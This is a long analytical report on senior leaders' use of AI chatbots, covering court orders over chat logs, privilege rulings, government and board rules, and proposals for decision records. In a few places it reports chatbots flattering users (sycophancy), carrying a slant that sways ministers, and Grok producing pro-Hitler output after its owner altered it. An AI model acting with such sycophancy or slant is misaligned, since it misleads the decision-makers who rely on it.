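In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The programmer Willison noted at the time that the order covered even temporary chats and the answers that paying customers received through the API, which lets a company's own software use a model. A chief executive who had deleted the five questions that month could not have made OpenAI erase them.

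The order to keep logs applied only to some types of account. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers, but not Enterprise accounts or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI kept most of those it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

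The Times and other publishers also obtained chats. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The National Law Review reports that the judge accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but noted that they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI complied. In March a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to produce five million chats in a separate case, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

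The risk to any one leader was small. OpenAI drew the 20 million logs at random from tens of billions, so a given chat had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded Enterprise, Business and API customers. OpenAI also removed personal details and restricted access. But removing names does not always disguise a subject, and the five questions about the Danish firm contained no names.

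### Are chats with an AI system legally privileged?

American law has two main protections that a leader might hope to use. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers, and in some courts their clients, prepare for litigation.

Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. The National Association of Attorneys General's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) reports that he used the free consumer version. Federal agents seized the documents when they arrested him. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy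 policy allowed it to train on users' messages and disclose them to third parties. His lawyers also had not told him to use Claude. Sending them the documents afterwards did not make the chats privileged, and he gave up any privilege over his lawyers' information by typing it into Claude.

Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* finds the reasoning on confidentiality hard to reconcile with the fact that email can stay privileged even though it passes through other companies' servers.

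*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four civil courts that ruled the other way in 2026. These courts held that people do not lose work-product protection just by using an AI tool, because the tool is not their opponent. One of them, in New York, blocked a demand that OpenAI hand over a man's entire ChatGPT account. But a Texas court ordered a company to produce the pages that were not real preparation for the case, and to list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. A Colorado court barred putting confidential material into consumer tools unless the provider's contract forbids training on it or disclosing it.

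These civil rulings would give little protection to the Dutch chief executive, because the five questions had nothing to do with a lawsuit. If shareholders later sued in an American court over the price, their lawyers could ask for the chats. Questions about legal risk are safer with the company's lawyers, who can decide whether to use an AI system themselves. Courts in other countries may apply different rules.

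### What intelligence services could do

The documented disclosures involve courts, police, litigants and careless users. An intelligence service has an obvious motive to read a minister's chats. It could try to break into the account or compel a provider in its own country to hand over the chats.

Police already use legal demands to obtain chatbot users' data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that in 2025 Forbes found what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. OpenAI's responses to warrants can include the text that users type and receive. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, raised the possibility of warrants to identify whoever typed a particular prompt. If a minister uses a foreign company's chatbot, the confidentiality of their questions therefore depends partly on that country's laws and its government's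 restraint.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that a minister's chats with an AI system are safe, because an intelligence service that read them would keep quiet and the minister might never notice. It is not evidence of an attack either. A government can reasonably plan for the possibility, as it does for phone taps, without assuming that someone has read every past chat.

### Consumer, enterprise, government and local systems

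The same model can be much more or less private depending on who runs it and under what contract. The first three rows of the table follow the terms OpenAI described in 2025. The last two describe typical arrangements, which vary.

| System | How long chats last | Use for training | Who else can read them | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's settings | The provider's reviewers | Courts can order the user or the provider to produce chats |
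| Enterprise account | The company's administrators decide; deleted chats last up to 30 days | Not by default | Company administrators, and provider staff as the contract allows | The 2025 preservation order did not apply, but others could |
| API with zero retention | The provider keeps no log | Not by default | Staff who run the company's own software | The provider has no stored chats to hand over, but the company may |
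| Government-hosted system | The department decides, within records law | Depends on the contract | Department administrators and contractors | Inquiries and requests for public records |
| Model on the organisation's own computers | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Its own IT staff | Courts can order the organisation to produce its copies |

All the 30-day limits have an exception for legal duties, which allowed the court to suspend them. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a company secretary should check the current contract, including any separate terms for search and other connected tools.

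An enterprise contract that forbids training and disclosure would weaken one of Rakoff's reasons for denying confidentiality, but the model would still not be a lawyer. Such a contract also moves some of the risk inside the organisation. In *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026), the Australian lawyer Valeska Bloch warns that a company AI system without proper access controls could make confidential board papers available to other employees. The telecoms company Telstra built a separate AI agent for its directors, who had not used AI for their board work before. Many boards also have rules about public tools.

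### What the remedies cost

Under zero retention, the provider keeps no logs that a court, an intruder or a curious employee could read later. The system also can't draw on earlier chats, so staff have to supply the background each time. The customer has to trust the provider to keep its promise, and the leader's own device may still hold a copy. Leaders with a legal duty to keep records need to save the exchange somewhere else.

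Leaders can hide who is asking by putting their questions through an aide. An aide who handles questions for several ministers gives away less than a minister's own account would. The aide can also leave out the minister's opinion, which reduces sycophancy. But one more person then knows what the minister is asking, and the minister can't easily ask follow-up questions. The aide also has to keep the screen out of sight, as the photograph of the British prime minister's aide showed.

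Splitting questions among providers keeps any one of them from seeing the whole plan, but the answers miss the connections between the parts. It also raises the chance that some part of the plan leaks, because more companies hold confidential information. If each provider has an independent 2% chance of leaking what it holds, using one provider means a 2% chance that the whole plan leaks. With three, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, but the chance that all three do is less than 1 in 100,000.

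Using several AI providers helps keep a question confidential only if each provider gets a different part of it. A leader who sends the full question to three providers' models to get independent opinions triples the number of places it could leak from. For sensitive decisions, staff could run several models through one secure system or ask all of them a less revealing version of the question.

A local model keeps leaders' questions inside the organisation, as long as nobody connects it to outside tools. The strongest models usually run only on their providers' servers, so a local model may give worse advice. The organisation also needs hardware and people who can secure it, and a neglected local system could be easier to break into than a large provider's.

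Suppose a leak would cost 20 million euros, as in the acquisition example, and the strongest model's advice is worth 1 million more than the local model's. The strongest model is then the better choice unless it adds more than a 5% chance of a leak (1 million / 20 million). If a leak would cost a government 1 billion euros and the better advice is still worth 1 million more, the limit falls to 0.1%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but 5% would be high for a well-run enterprise account, while few people could confidently rule out a 0.1% chance.

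The easiest way to keep a question confidential is often not to send it to an outside AI system. The Dutch chief executive could have used a calculator to work out the interest on the loan, 10.8 million euros a year. The press office could have checked the calendar in Copenhagen, and the company's lawyers could have answered the question about Danish employees. A local model or an industry directory could have listed the container makers. That would leave only the question about families who sell their businesses, which thousands of other people might ask.

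## Government and boardroom rules for leaders who use chatbots

Leaders can take all the precautions described so far voluntarily, or a formal rule can require them. Most governments have written their chatbot rules for civil servants, and these rules protect information more than judgment. Britain's rules also cover ministers. Guidance for company boards deals more with judgment, but many boards have no policy.

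A rule's effect on leaders depends on whom it binds, which tools and data it covers, whether it limits reliance on AI advice, and who can enforce it against the person at the top. Suppose a ministry's only rule is "Staff must not enter sensitive information into public chatbots." The minister may not count as staff. Even a minister who does could, without breaking the rule, ask an approved chatbot which of two hospitals to close and act on its answer with no further thought.

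### Britain's rules for ministers

In June 2026 several British departments answered the same parliamentary question about whether ministers, special advisers (ministers' political appointees) and officials could use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok for official duties. The Home Office (2026) replied that all three groups may use only tools their department has approved, and that consumer versions need specific approval for official business. HM Treasury (2026) gives its ministers Copilot and an internal tool called HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT.

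The departments word their rules differently. The Department for Education also limits ministers to approved tools, but it bars consumer chatbots only "for use with departmental information", so it is less clear whether a minister could ask ChatGPT a general question about exam reform. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) said consumer chatbots are not routinely permitted, which leaves room for exceptions.

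The Central Digital and Data Office's *The use of generative AI in government* (2023) summarised guidance that told civil servants never to give public tools anything that "reveals the intent of government". That would have ruled out questions like the Dutch chief executive's. Besides this security rule, the guidance told civil servants to check AI output.

The government has disclosed less about how it prevents overreliance. An MP asked how it ensures the accuracy of AI in ministerial advice. *Ministers* (DSIT, 2026), the technology department's answer, cited an ethics framework with guidance and a self-assessment for teams. In 2025 another MP asked whether anyone used AI to write submissions to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office (2025) referred the MP to an earlier answer, which listed general frameworks. Neither reply showed whether the prime minister was reading AI-written advice.

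Official use is also hard to separate from personal use. In 2025 the press obtained questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT about British businesses and AI, and about which podcasts to appear on. A government spokesperson said his use of ChatGPT did not replace officials' advice, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business. But Narayan uses ChatGPT personally for "core research" and background information. If some of that research shapes a policy, a rule about official business may not cover his ChatGPT use.

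In their answers, the Home Office and the Treasury mention no penalty for breaking the rule. Under Britain's Ministerial Code, the prime minister is the final judge of ministers' conduct, so a prime minister who broke the rule would be accountable mainly to Parliament, the party and voters.

### Rules in other countries

*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. This rule limits reliance on AI because it bars this use however secure the tool is. Ireland's cyber security centre had earlier advised departments to restrict access to generative AI by default and not to draft policy with it, according to Business Post's *Cyber security body warns civil servants of dangers of using ChatGPT*. Both measures protect ministers from some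 AI-written material, but neither stops a minister from asking a chatbot directly.

The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* gives agencies advice covering employees, contractors and consultants who work with government information. It tells agencies to adapt the advice to their own risks.

The White House budget office told US federal agencies in 2025 to write their own policies on generative AI. Its memorandum, M-25-21, also required human oversight and testing when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Those requirements would probably not apply to an official who asks a chatbot for a second opinion. The budget office works for the president, so it cannot enforce a rule against him. The Senate has authorised staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work, according to *Senate Approves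 ChatGPT, Gemini & Copilot*, a blog post by Gend, a company that sells AI services.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines bar staff from giving online AI tools any information that is not already public. They also tell staff not to copy AI output directly into official texts or rely on these tools for critical and time-sensitive work.

| Government | People the rules address | Limits on reliance | Position of the head of government |
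|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, special advisers and officials | General guidance on checking output | Covered as a minister, but also the final judge of breaches |
| Ireland | Civil servants | No AI-generated answers to parliament or the media | Not addressed |
| Australia | Agency employees, contractors and consultants | The access guidance mainly concerns tools and information | Not addressed |
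| United States | Federal agencies | Human oversight of certain high-impact uses | The president's own office issues the rules |
| European Commission | Staff | No direct copying into official texts and no critical, time-sensitive use | Not addressed |

The uploads by the acting head of the American cybersecurity agency showed that a rule can apply to senior people without restraining them. An exception for a leader is safer if someone who does not report to that leader must approve it.

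### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could make people overconfident in it. She told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

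That reply addressed security, but Dignum's main objection was about reliance. A prime minister who shares no secrets with a chatbot could still let it narrow the options he considers. Two Swedish government agencies published guidelines on generative AI for public administration in January 2025. Neither side seems to have cited a rule that Kristersson had broken.

Whether his habit was harmful depends on details he did not give. If he read his officials' advice and formed a view before asking the chatbot for the opposite case, that was a sensible way to look for gaps. If he told the chatbot which policy he favoured and asked whether it was a good one, sycophancy could have made its agreement almost worthless. A rule about secret information would not distinguish between these two habits.

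### The speech draft on a train

The photographs of Andy Burnham's aide using ChatGPT, mentioned at the start, were a test of the British rules that the departments had set out five months earlier. A fellow train passenger reportedly took them the day before Burnham spoke to the Welsh Labour conference in Cardiff. Downing Street responded that the aide had sought feedback on a finished draft, according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026), a news agency report. It adds that ChatGPT's suggestions were not used in the final speech.

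The rule bars special advisers from using certain tools, including the consumer version of ChatGPT, for official business. But it is unclear whether the aide was using a consumer account, and a party conference speech may not be official business. The rule could therefore apply when an aide uses ChatGPT on the prime minister's speech to Parliament, but not when the same aide uses it in the same way on a speech to the party.

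The draft was also due to become public within a day, so a leak would probably have done little harm unless the draft contained an unannounced policy. Downing Street's defence was mostly about authorship. The June answers would not have settled that question either, because they regulate which tool an adviser uses but not how much of a speech the tool may write.

### The Australian institute's guidance for boards

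The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) interviewed chairs, directors and experts for its guidance, *AI use by directors and boards*. The guidance is intended as a prompt for discussion, not a standard. It suggests six questions for boards, including whether the board has discussed its members' AI use, whether directors have approved tools and training, and whether the board has written protocols. It also lists six red flags. The last column of this table is an inference about who could spot each one.

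| Red flag | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a public AI tool to analyse board papers | IT staff, if it happens on a company device |
| Directors rely on an AI summary without reading the papers | Often only the director |
| Directors use AI to do management's job or avoid questioning managers | Managers, who get instructions or silence instead of questions |
| AI makes up for poor board papers | The company secretary |
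| Nobody checks AI output, such as draft minutes | The company secretary |
| Nothing limits the company information that directors can reach through AI tools | IT staff |

Four of the six items on the list concern how people use the output or divide their responsibilities, so the list covers much more than security. The most serious failure of judgment, relying on a summary alone, is also the hardest to detect. A chair could test for it by asking each director about something in the papers that the summary left out.

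AICD also recommends letting directors contribute before anyone prompts an AI system in a meeting, to avoid anchoring. That fits the experiments on what people read first, though those did not involve boards. AICD's advice on groupthink is less convincing. AICD notes that directors who enter similar prompts will probably get different answers, because chatbots have some built-in randomness. But differently worded answers can still share a slant, and rewording the question added no independent opinions in Kohli's tests.

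The guidance describes a few boards that have gone further. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has an AI adviser called Alice Ing, which appears on an iPad at meetings and answers questions about governance and past decisions, though it is not yet a significant contributor. Women for Election, a non-profit organisation, used an AI model to challenge its plans at a strategy day. The model helped expose overlooked patterns, but its replies could disrupt the conversation, and some participants were uncomfortable with it. Neither case had a comparison board, so the examples show only that such arrangements are possible.

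### What an Australian judge added

In March 2026 Australia's Federal Court decided *ASIC v Bekier*, the corporate regulator ASIC's case against former leaders of the casino company Star Entertainment. Directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when some papers arrived minutes beforehand. Justice Michael Lee rejected that argument and discussed whether AI could help directors get through that much reading.

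Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports that Lee saw considerable potential in AI but said that a summary could not replace careful reading and questioning of the papers. Managers should also supply papers that directors can digest without an AI summary. According to *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), he said that "any use of AI should be controlled and transparent" and that boards would be prudent to adopt formal policies. His remarks covered both managers who use AI to prepare papers and directors who use it to read them.

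The remarks are guidance, not a binding rule, because the outcome of the case did not depend on anyone's use of AI. The court found that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but it cleared the chairman and the other non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that these directors could rely on the two executives to raise serious risks, even though some of the information was in the board papers, occasionally buried in appendices.

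Suppose page 412 of a board pack mentions that a bank has frozen one of the company's accounts over suspected money laundering. If the general counsel fails to raise it, a director may be able to argue that raising it was the general counsel's job. That argument is much weaker if the director read only an AI summary that omitted the freeze, because a chatbot has no legal duty to warn anyone. AICD thinks such a director is unlikely to have acted with due care.

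Lawyers disagree about how much AI use the judgment allows directors. Sharry and colleagues list many acceptable uses, from finding anomalies in accounts to drafting questions, provided directors still analyse the papers themselves. Maddocks sees no clear way for directors to use AI to carry out their duties and advises boards to get legal advice first. Maddocks also suggests that Lee's refusal to let directors delegate judgment partly reflects AI's weak reasoning. But directors could not delegate their judgment to a more capable model either, because the duty is personal to them.

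Refusing to use AI may eventually carry a legal risk too. The lawyer Valeska Bloch told Bolton that directors must act on an informed basis. If AI can materially improve the analysis available to them, that duty may come to require its use in some situations, though no court seems to have ruled that it does.

### Relying on a chatbot as an adviser

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely on advice in good faith. Section 141(e) of its corporation law covers company records and reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from any other person if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

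A chatbot is hard to fit into this list because it is not a person, officer or employee. If a director privately asks a chatbot whether a merger price is fair and votes on its answer, the director cannot name anyone who gave the advice. If the finance director instead uses AI to prepare a valuation, checks it and presents it to the board, the other directors are relying on an officer's report, which the law covers. The company might also argue that it carefully chose the firm that supplied the AI tool, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

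Even advice from a person does not protect directors who ask no questions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a meeting of about two hours, based mostly on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. They had seen no valuation study and had not asked how he arrived at the price. A board that approved a deal on an unexplained chatbot recommendation could face the same criticism.

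Australian law similarly protects directors who rely on employees, experts and other directors, provided they also make an independent assessment. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgment. These rules give boards a reason to have a named officer present AI advice and take responsibility for it, though this improves the decision itself only if the officer checks the advice.

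### How many boards have rules

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed members of an American association of governance professionals in March and April 2026. The respondents, mainly company secretaries and lawyers, came from 92 public and 14 private companies. Among the public companies, 47% did not expressly support using AI in board work, and 51% of those that answered had no board-specific policy or guidance on it.

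Of the public-company respondents, 71% were unsure whether their boards had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. The figure was 85% at mid-sized companies and 62% at large ones. Most of these respondents, who would normally help to run a policy on AI use, therefore did not know whether their boards needed one.

Existing policies commonly cover security, acceptable use and legal matters. Only about six of the 72 public companies that answered (8%) expected directors to review AI output, check its sources or test its accuracy, compared with two of the 11 private companies (18%). The sample is small, and companies that belong to a governance association may be more careful than others.

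A Canadian survey of 123 directors, cited by AICD, found that many were experimenting with AI individually while formal use remained limited. Directors may therefore know about AI use that company secretaries have not seen, so an anonymous survey of directors would probably give a board a better estimate of that use.

### Should leaders face tighter limits?

The democratic objection to a prime minister taking advice from a chatbot is stronger when it rests on accountability than on election alone. Critics argue that voters chose the prime minister and not the chatbot, but voters did not choose the prime minister's officials either. However, a parliamentary committee can ask an official why they recommended a policy and what they left out, and a minister can replace an official who gives poor advice. The committee can't question a chatbot in the same way, because the chatbot's explanation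 may not reflect how it produced the answer.

Security is the easiest objection to answer, because a department can provide a protected tool. But that tool may still be slanted or sycophantic, so most of the risk to decisions remains. Slant is a better reason for concern than security, because several ministers may consult the same model, and Fisher's experiment suggests that its slant may sway them even if they recognise it.

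Defenders' argument that a chatbot is just one more source, like a newspaper or a friend, is reasonable when the leader has other sources and reads them first. It is weaker when officials have used the same model to write the briefing, because the leader's second opinion then repeats the first. The same chatbot may also advise many cabinet members, which a friend usually doesn't.

The defenders' other argument is that bans lead people to hide their use. Bloch calls unauthorised use the most common AI mistake she sees directors make, and notes that companies often don't give them an approved tool. Nicholas Davis, a professor who discusses AI with leaders, told Bolton that those who admit to using it start to regret it when others at the table become judgmental. Trendall (2025) reported in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions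 barred ChatGPT and similar tools in 2024, then lifted the ban the next year except for DeepSeek. None of this evidence compares similar organisations with and without a ban, so it doesn't show how much hidden use a ban causes.

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for the argument to succeed. Suppose a ban cuts use by a share *c*, and each hidden use does *k* times as much harm as an open one. The ban reduces total harm only if

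(1 − *c*) × *k* < 1

A ban that halves chatbot use reduces harm only if hidden use is less than twice as harmful as open use. That is far from certain, because a director who hides a chatbot's advice is likely to use a personal account and can't ask colleagues to check the answer. If the company offers a good approved tool and the ban cuts outside use by 90%, the ban reduces harm as long as hidden use is less than ten times as harmful. This calculation leaves out the benefits of good AI advice, which a ban without an alternative would also lose.

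The best case is therefore for banning unapproved tools while providing an approved one, and adding a rule about reliance. For a company board, it might read:

> This rule applies to every director, including the chair and the chief executive. Use only the company's AI system for board work. Read each board paper before any AI summary of it, and write down your own view before asking the AI for a recommendation. Tell the board if AI advice affected your position. The company secretary will report breaches and exceptions to the audit committee.

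The company can enforce the second sentence, at least on company devices, with technical controls that also apply to the chief executive. It can't tell whether a director read the paper first. The reporting line matters because a company secretary would have little reason to report the chair's breach to the chair. A cabinet has no equivalent of an audit committee, so a government might give the task to a senior official with a right to inform Parliament.

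### Whether such rules improve decisions

No published study seems to have tested whether rules on leaders' use of chatbots improve their decisions. The American sentencing ranges described earlier are some evidence that formal rules can change how senior professionals decide, at least while the rules are mandatory. Most chatbot guidance, however, is advisory. Rules for judges are also easier to enforce because judges work in public and others can compare their decisions.

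Researchers could test a rule with the boards of public hospitals, choosing at random which boards adopt it first. Six months later, every board would receive two practice papers with AI summaries. One summary would leave out a serious risk that the paper describes, and the other would be accurate. The researchers would compare how many boards in each group found the missing risk, how long they took, and how many rejected the sound advice. An anonymous survey could measure undisclosed chatbot use.

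With 30 boards in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 75% in the share of boards that found the risk. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 170 boards in each group. That is probably too many for one country's hospitals, but a government could also include schools, universities and local councils.

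## Recording how AI advice entered a decision

A board can't tell whether its directors formed their own views before reading AI advice unless they wrote those views down. A decision record stores those views with the inputs and the team's reasons, so an investigator can see what the AI advice changed. Laws on official records don't reliably preserve that evidence, as a dispute over President Trump's chats with Grok has shown.

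### What the record should contain

A useful record of a major decision has these entries:

- the question, worded before anyone asked an AI system
- each member's view before the AI advice, with a rough level of confidence
- the model, its version, the date and settings such as memory or web search
- the full prompts and answers, and the documents the system read
- what the team accepted or rejected from the advice, and why
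- the checks that staff made, and their results
- any dissent, in the dissenter's own words
- one named owner who can explain the AI system's part in the decision

The most valuable entry is probably what each member thought before seeing the advice, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In Fisher's political experiment, almost half of those who used a biased chatbot did not recognise the bias. Comparing members' views before and after the advice can show a change even if nobody noticed the bias.

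Staff should save the answer as well as the prompt. Providers update their models, and even the same version can answer differently each time, so running the prompt again a year later may not reproduce the advice.

Suppose a ferry company must decide whether to refit its oldest ship for 9 million euros or buy a new one for 38 million. The record might look like this.

| Entry | What the company secretary wrote |
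|---|---|
| Question | Should we refit the ferry or replace it? |
| Views before the AI advice | Chair: refit, 60% sure. Finance director: refit, 80% sure. Operations director: replace, 70% sure, because the crew has found new cracks in the hull. Safety director: undecided. |
| AI system | The company's licensed assistant, version 4.1, on 2 May. Memory and web search off. |
| Prompts and sources | One neutral question, saved with the full answer. The system read the 2023 hull survey, the repair log and both shipyards' bids. |
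| AI advice | Refit the ferry, which should then last ten years. |
| Accepted | The fuel costs, after the finance team recalculated them. |
| Rejected | The ten-year estimate, because the hull survey is older than the cracks. |
| Checks | A surveyor inspected the hull on 9 May and expects it to last four years after a refit. The secretary phoned both shipyards on numbers already on file to confirm their bids. |
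| Decision | Buy a new ferry, by three votes to one. |
| Dissent | Finance director: "We should have priced a second-hand ferry first." |
| Owner and checker | The planning manager is the owner. The company secretary checks the record. |

The record makes the reasoning easy to test. The refit would cost 0.9 million euros a year if the refitted ferry lasted ten years, and 2.25 million if it lasted four. A new ferry that lasts 30 years costs about 1.27 million a year, ignoring interest and running costs. The refit is therefore cheaper only if the old ferry lasts more than about seven years, and the board rejected the only AI claim that it would last that long.

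Suppose someone discovers a year later that a shipyard employee had altered the hull survey in the company's files. The record shows that the AI system read the survey, that its ten-year estimate depended on it, and that the board relied on a new inspection instead. Without the record, the directors would have to reconstruct this from memory.

### The AlgorithmWatch guidelines

The AlgorithmWatch guidelines of June 2026, which recommend swap tests, also explain how politicians and officials should document their use of chatbots. Helming and Marsh found that existing guidance often tells people to check AI output without specifying what to look for beyond factual errors and obvious bias. They propose three principles:

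1. Treat every chatbot answer as a first draft that reflects choices you didn't make.
2. Show how you challenged or accepted those choices.
3. As an organisation, learn to use AI together by recording and discussing experiences.

The procedure applies whenever a chatbot could affect a team's goal, which interests the team puts first, how it explains causes, which options it considers or how it justifies a recommendation. The procedure usually doesn't cover copying figures into a table, though someone should still check them.

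For work that does fall within the procedure, the team names one owner, who does the task and answers for what it accepts from the chatbot. It also names a checker, who may be more senior or have special skills in AI accountability. The owner keeps a short record that answers three questions:

1. Which parts of the work did the chatbot affect, and what did it add?
2. Which of its suggestions did the team adopt, and which did it doubt or treat only as a starting point for more research?
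3. Did the team look at the problem in other ways or explore other options where this was important, and how?

If the checker isn't satisfied, the owner has to challenge the chatbot's answers again and update the record. Helming and Marsh warn that an approver who can't point to any alternative framing the team considered may be rubber-stamping the decision, or formally approving it without a meaningful review.

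Their fictional example shows what a checker can add. An official drafts a ministerial brief on traffic congestion with a chatbot's help and keeps good notes. The manager reads the notes, suspects that the chatbot influenced the first shortlist too much, and decides to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's.

When the department in the example later compares six briefs, it finds that the chatbots usually start with congestion pricing and mention retailers and disability groups only when asked. Nobody could have seen that pattern in a single record. The review also guards against false agreement by revealing similar chatbot answers, which Helming and Marsh advise treating as shared influence rather than consensus.

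The example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works. The method is also harder to apply to a minister who consults a chatbot alone, since no one in the office is more senior. A private secretary could check the minister's work, but would need permission to send it back.

### When a chat becomes a US federal record

In *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (August 2026), William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies guidance on which AI materials the Federal Records Act requires them to keep. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Whether there is a record depends on what happens to the answer, such as whether officials rely on it in a decision, share it with colleagues or save it in an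 agency system.

In one example from the guidance, an employee asks an AI system about possible topics for a white paper. She leaves the chat log on in case she needs it, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. Those chats are probably not federal records, so the agency can delete them freely.

An agency can destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but some schedules let it do so quickly. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial reasons, the record is "transitory" and the agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. An agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, which staff use to make a later record, once the later one exists. Otherwise the schedule depends on the final product, so an email written with AI follows the schedule for emails.

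The table applies these rules to four situations. The last row is an interpretation, because the guidance doesn't discuss that case directly.

| What an official does | Is the chat a federal record? | When the agency may destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Explores a topic, then drops it | Probably not | At any time |
| Saves an AI summary in the agency's system and sends it to colleagues for official use | Probably | When the schedule for that kind of document allows |
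| Saves an AI draft for official use and turns it into a final report | Probably | Possibly as soon as the final report exists |
| Asks ChatGPT which option to choose, follows the answer and saves nothing | Unclear | At any time, if it is not a record |

The official in the last row relied on the answer to make a decision, which is a reason to treat the answer as a record. But the National Archives says that material on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" something the agency has received, unless someone downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it officially. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding whether a chat is a record, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the chat.

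The third row also has a gap. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot slanted a report would want to compare the first AI draft with the final version, but the agency may have lawfully destroyed the draft. A decision record closes both gaps if the owner saves the chat in the official file and the agency sets a retention period that lasts as long as the decision matters.

### The White House and Grok

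The Federal Records Act covers agencies, while the Presidential Records Act covers the president and White House staff. On 28 October 2026, two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump that any prompts he or his staff had submitted to chatbots in the course of official duties, and the answers, belonged to the United States and had to be preserved under the Presidential Records Act. The letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

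The demand followed a TIME report about an Oval Office meeting in December 2025 with Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) says an official who was there told the magazine that Trump had spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage from TIME in which the official recalled that, when asked about capturing Nicolás Maduro, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

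American forces seized Maduro the following month, but that doesn't show that Grok changed Trump's mind. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the reported question was about how people would react, not whether to act. A complete chat log would confirm the wording, but it couldn't show what Trump had intended beforehand. A note of his view, written and dated before the conversation, would be better evidence.

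Raskin and Garcia also argued that a chatbot's owner can alter its answers. They cited Grok, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after Musk changed it to make it less "politically correct". This example shows that such changes are possible, but not that anyone tampered with the answer about Venezuela.

The letter includes a case where recording the source could have helped more directly. It cites a CNN report that the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. If the report had named the chatbot as its source, readers would have had a reason to check the cargo first. The Korea Times notes that the episode doesn't establish that Grok was involved.

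The congressmen asked for a briefing by 11 November. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* reports that a White House official had told Politico that "the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law". That leaves open whether the White House counts chats with Grok as required records.

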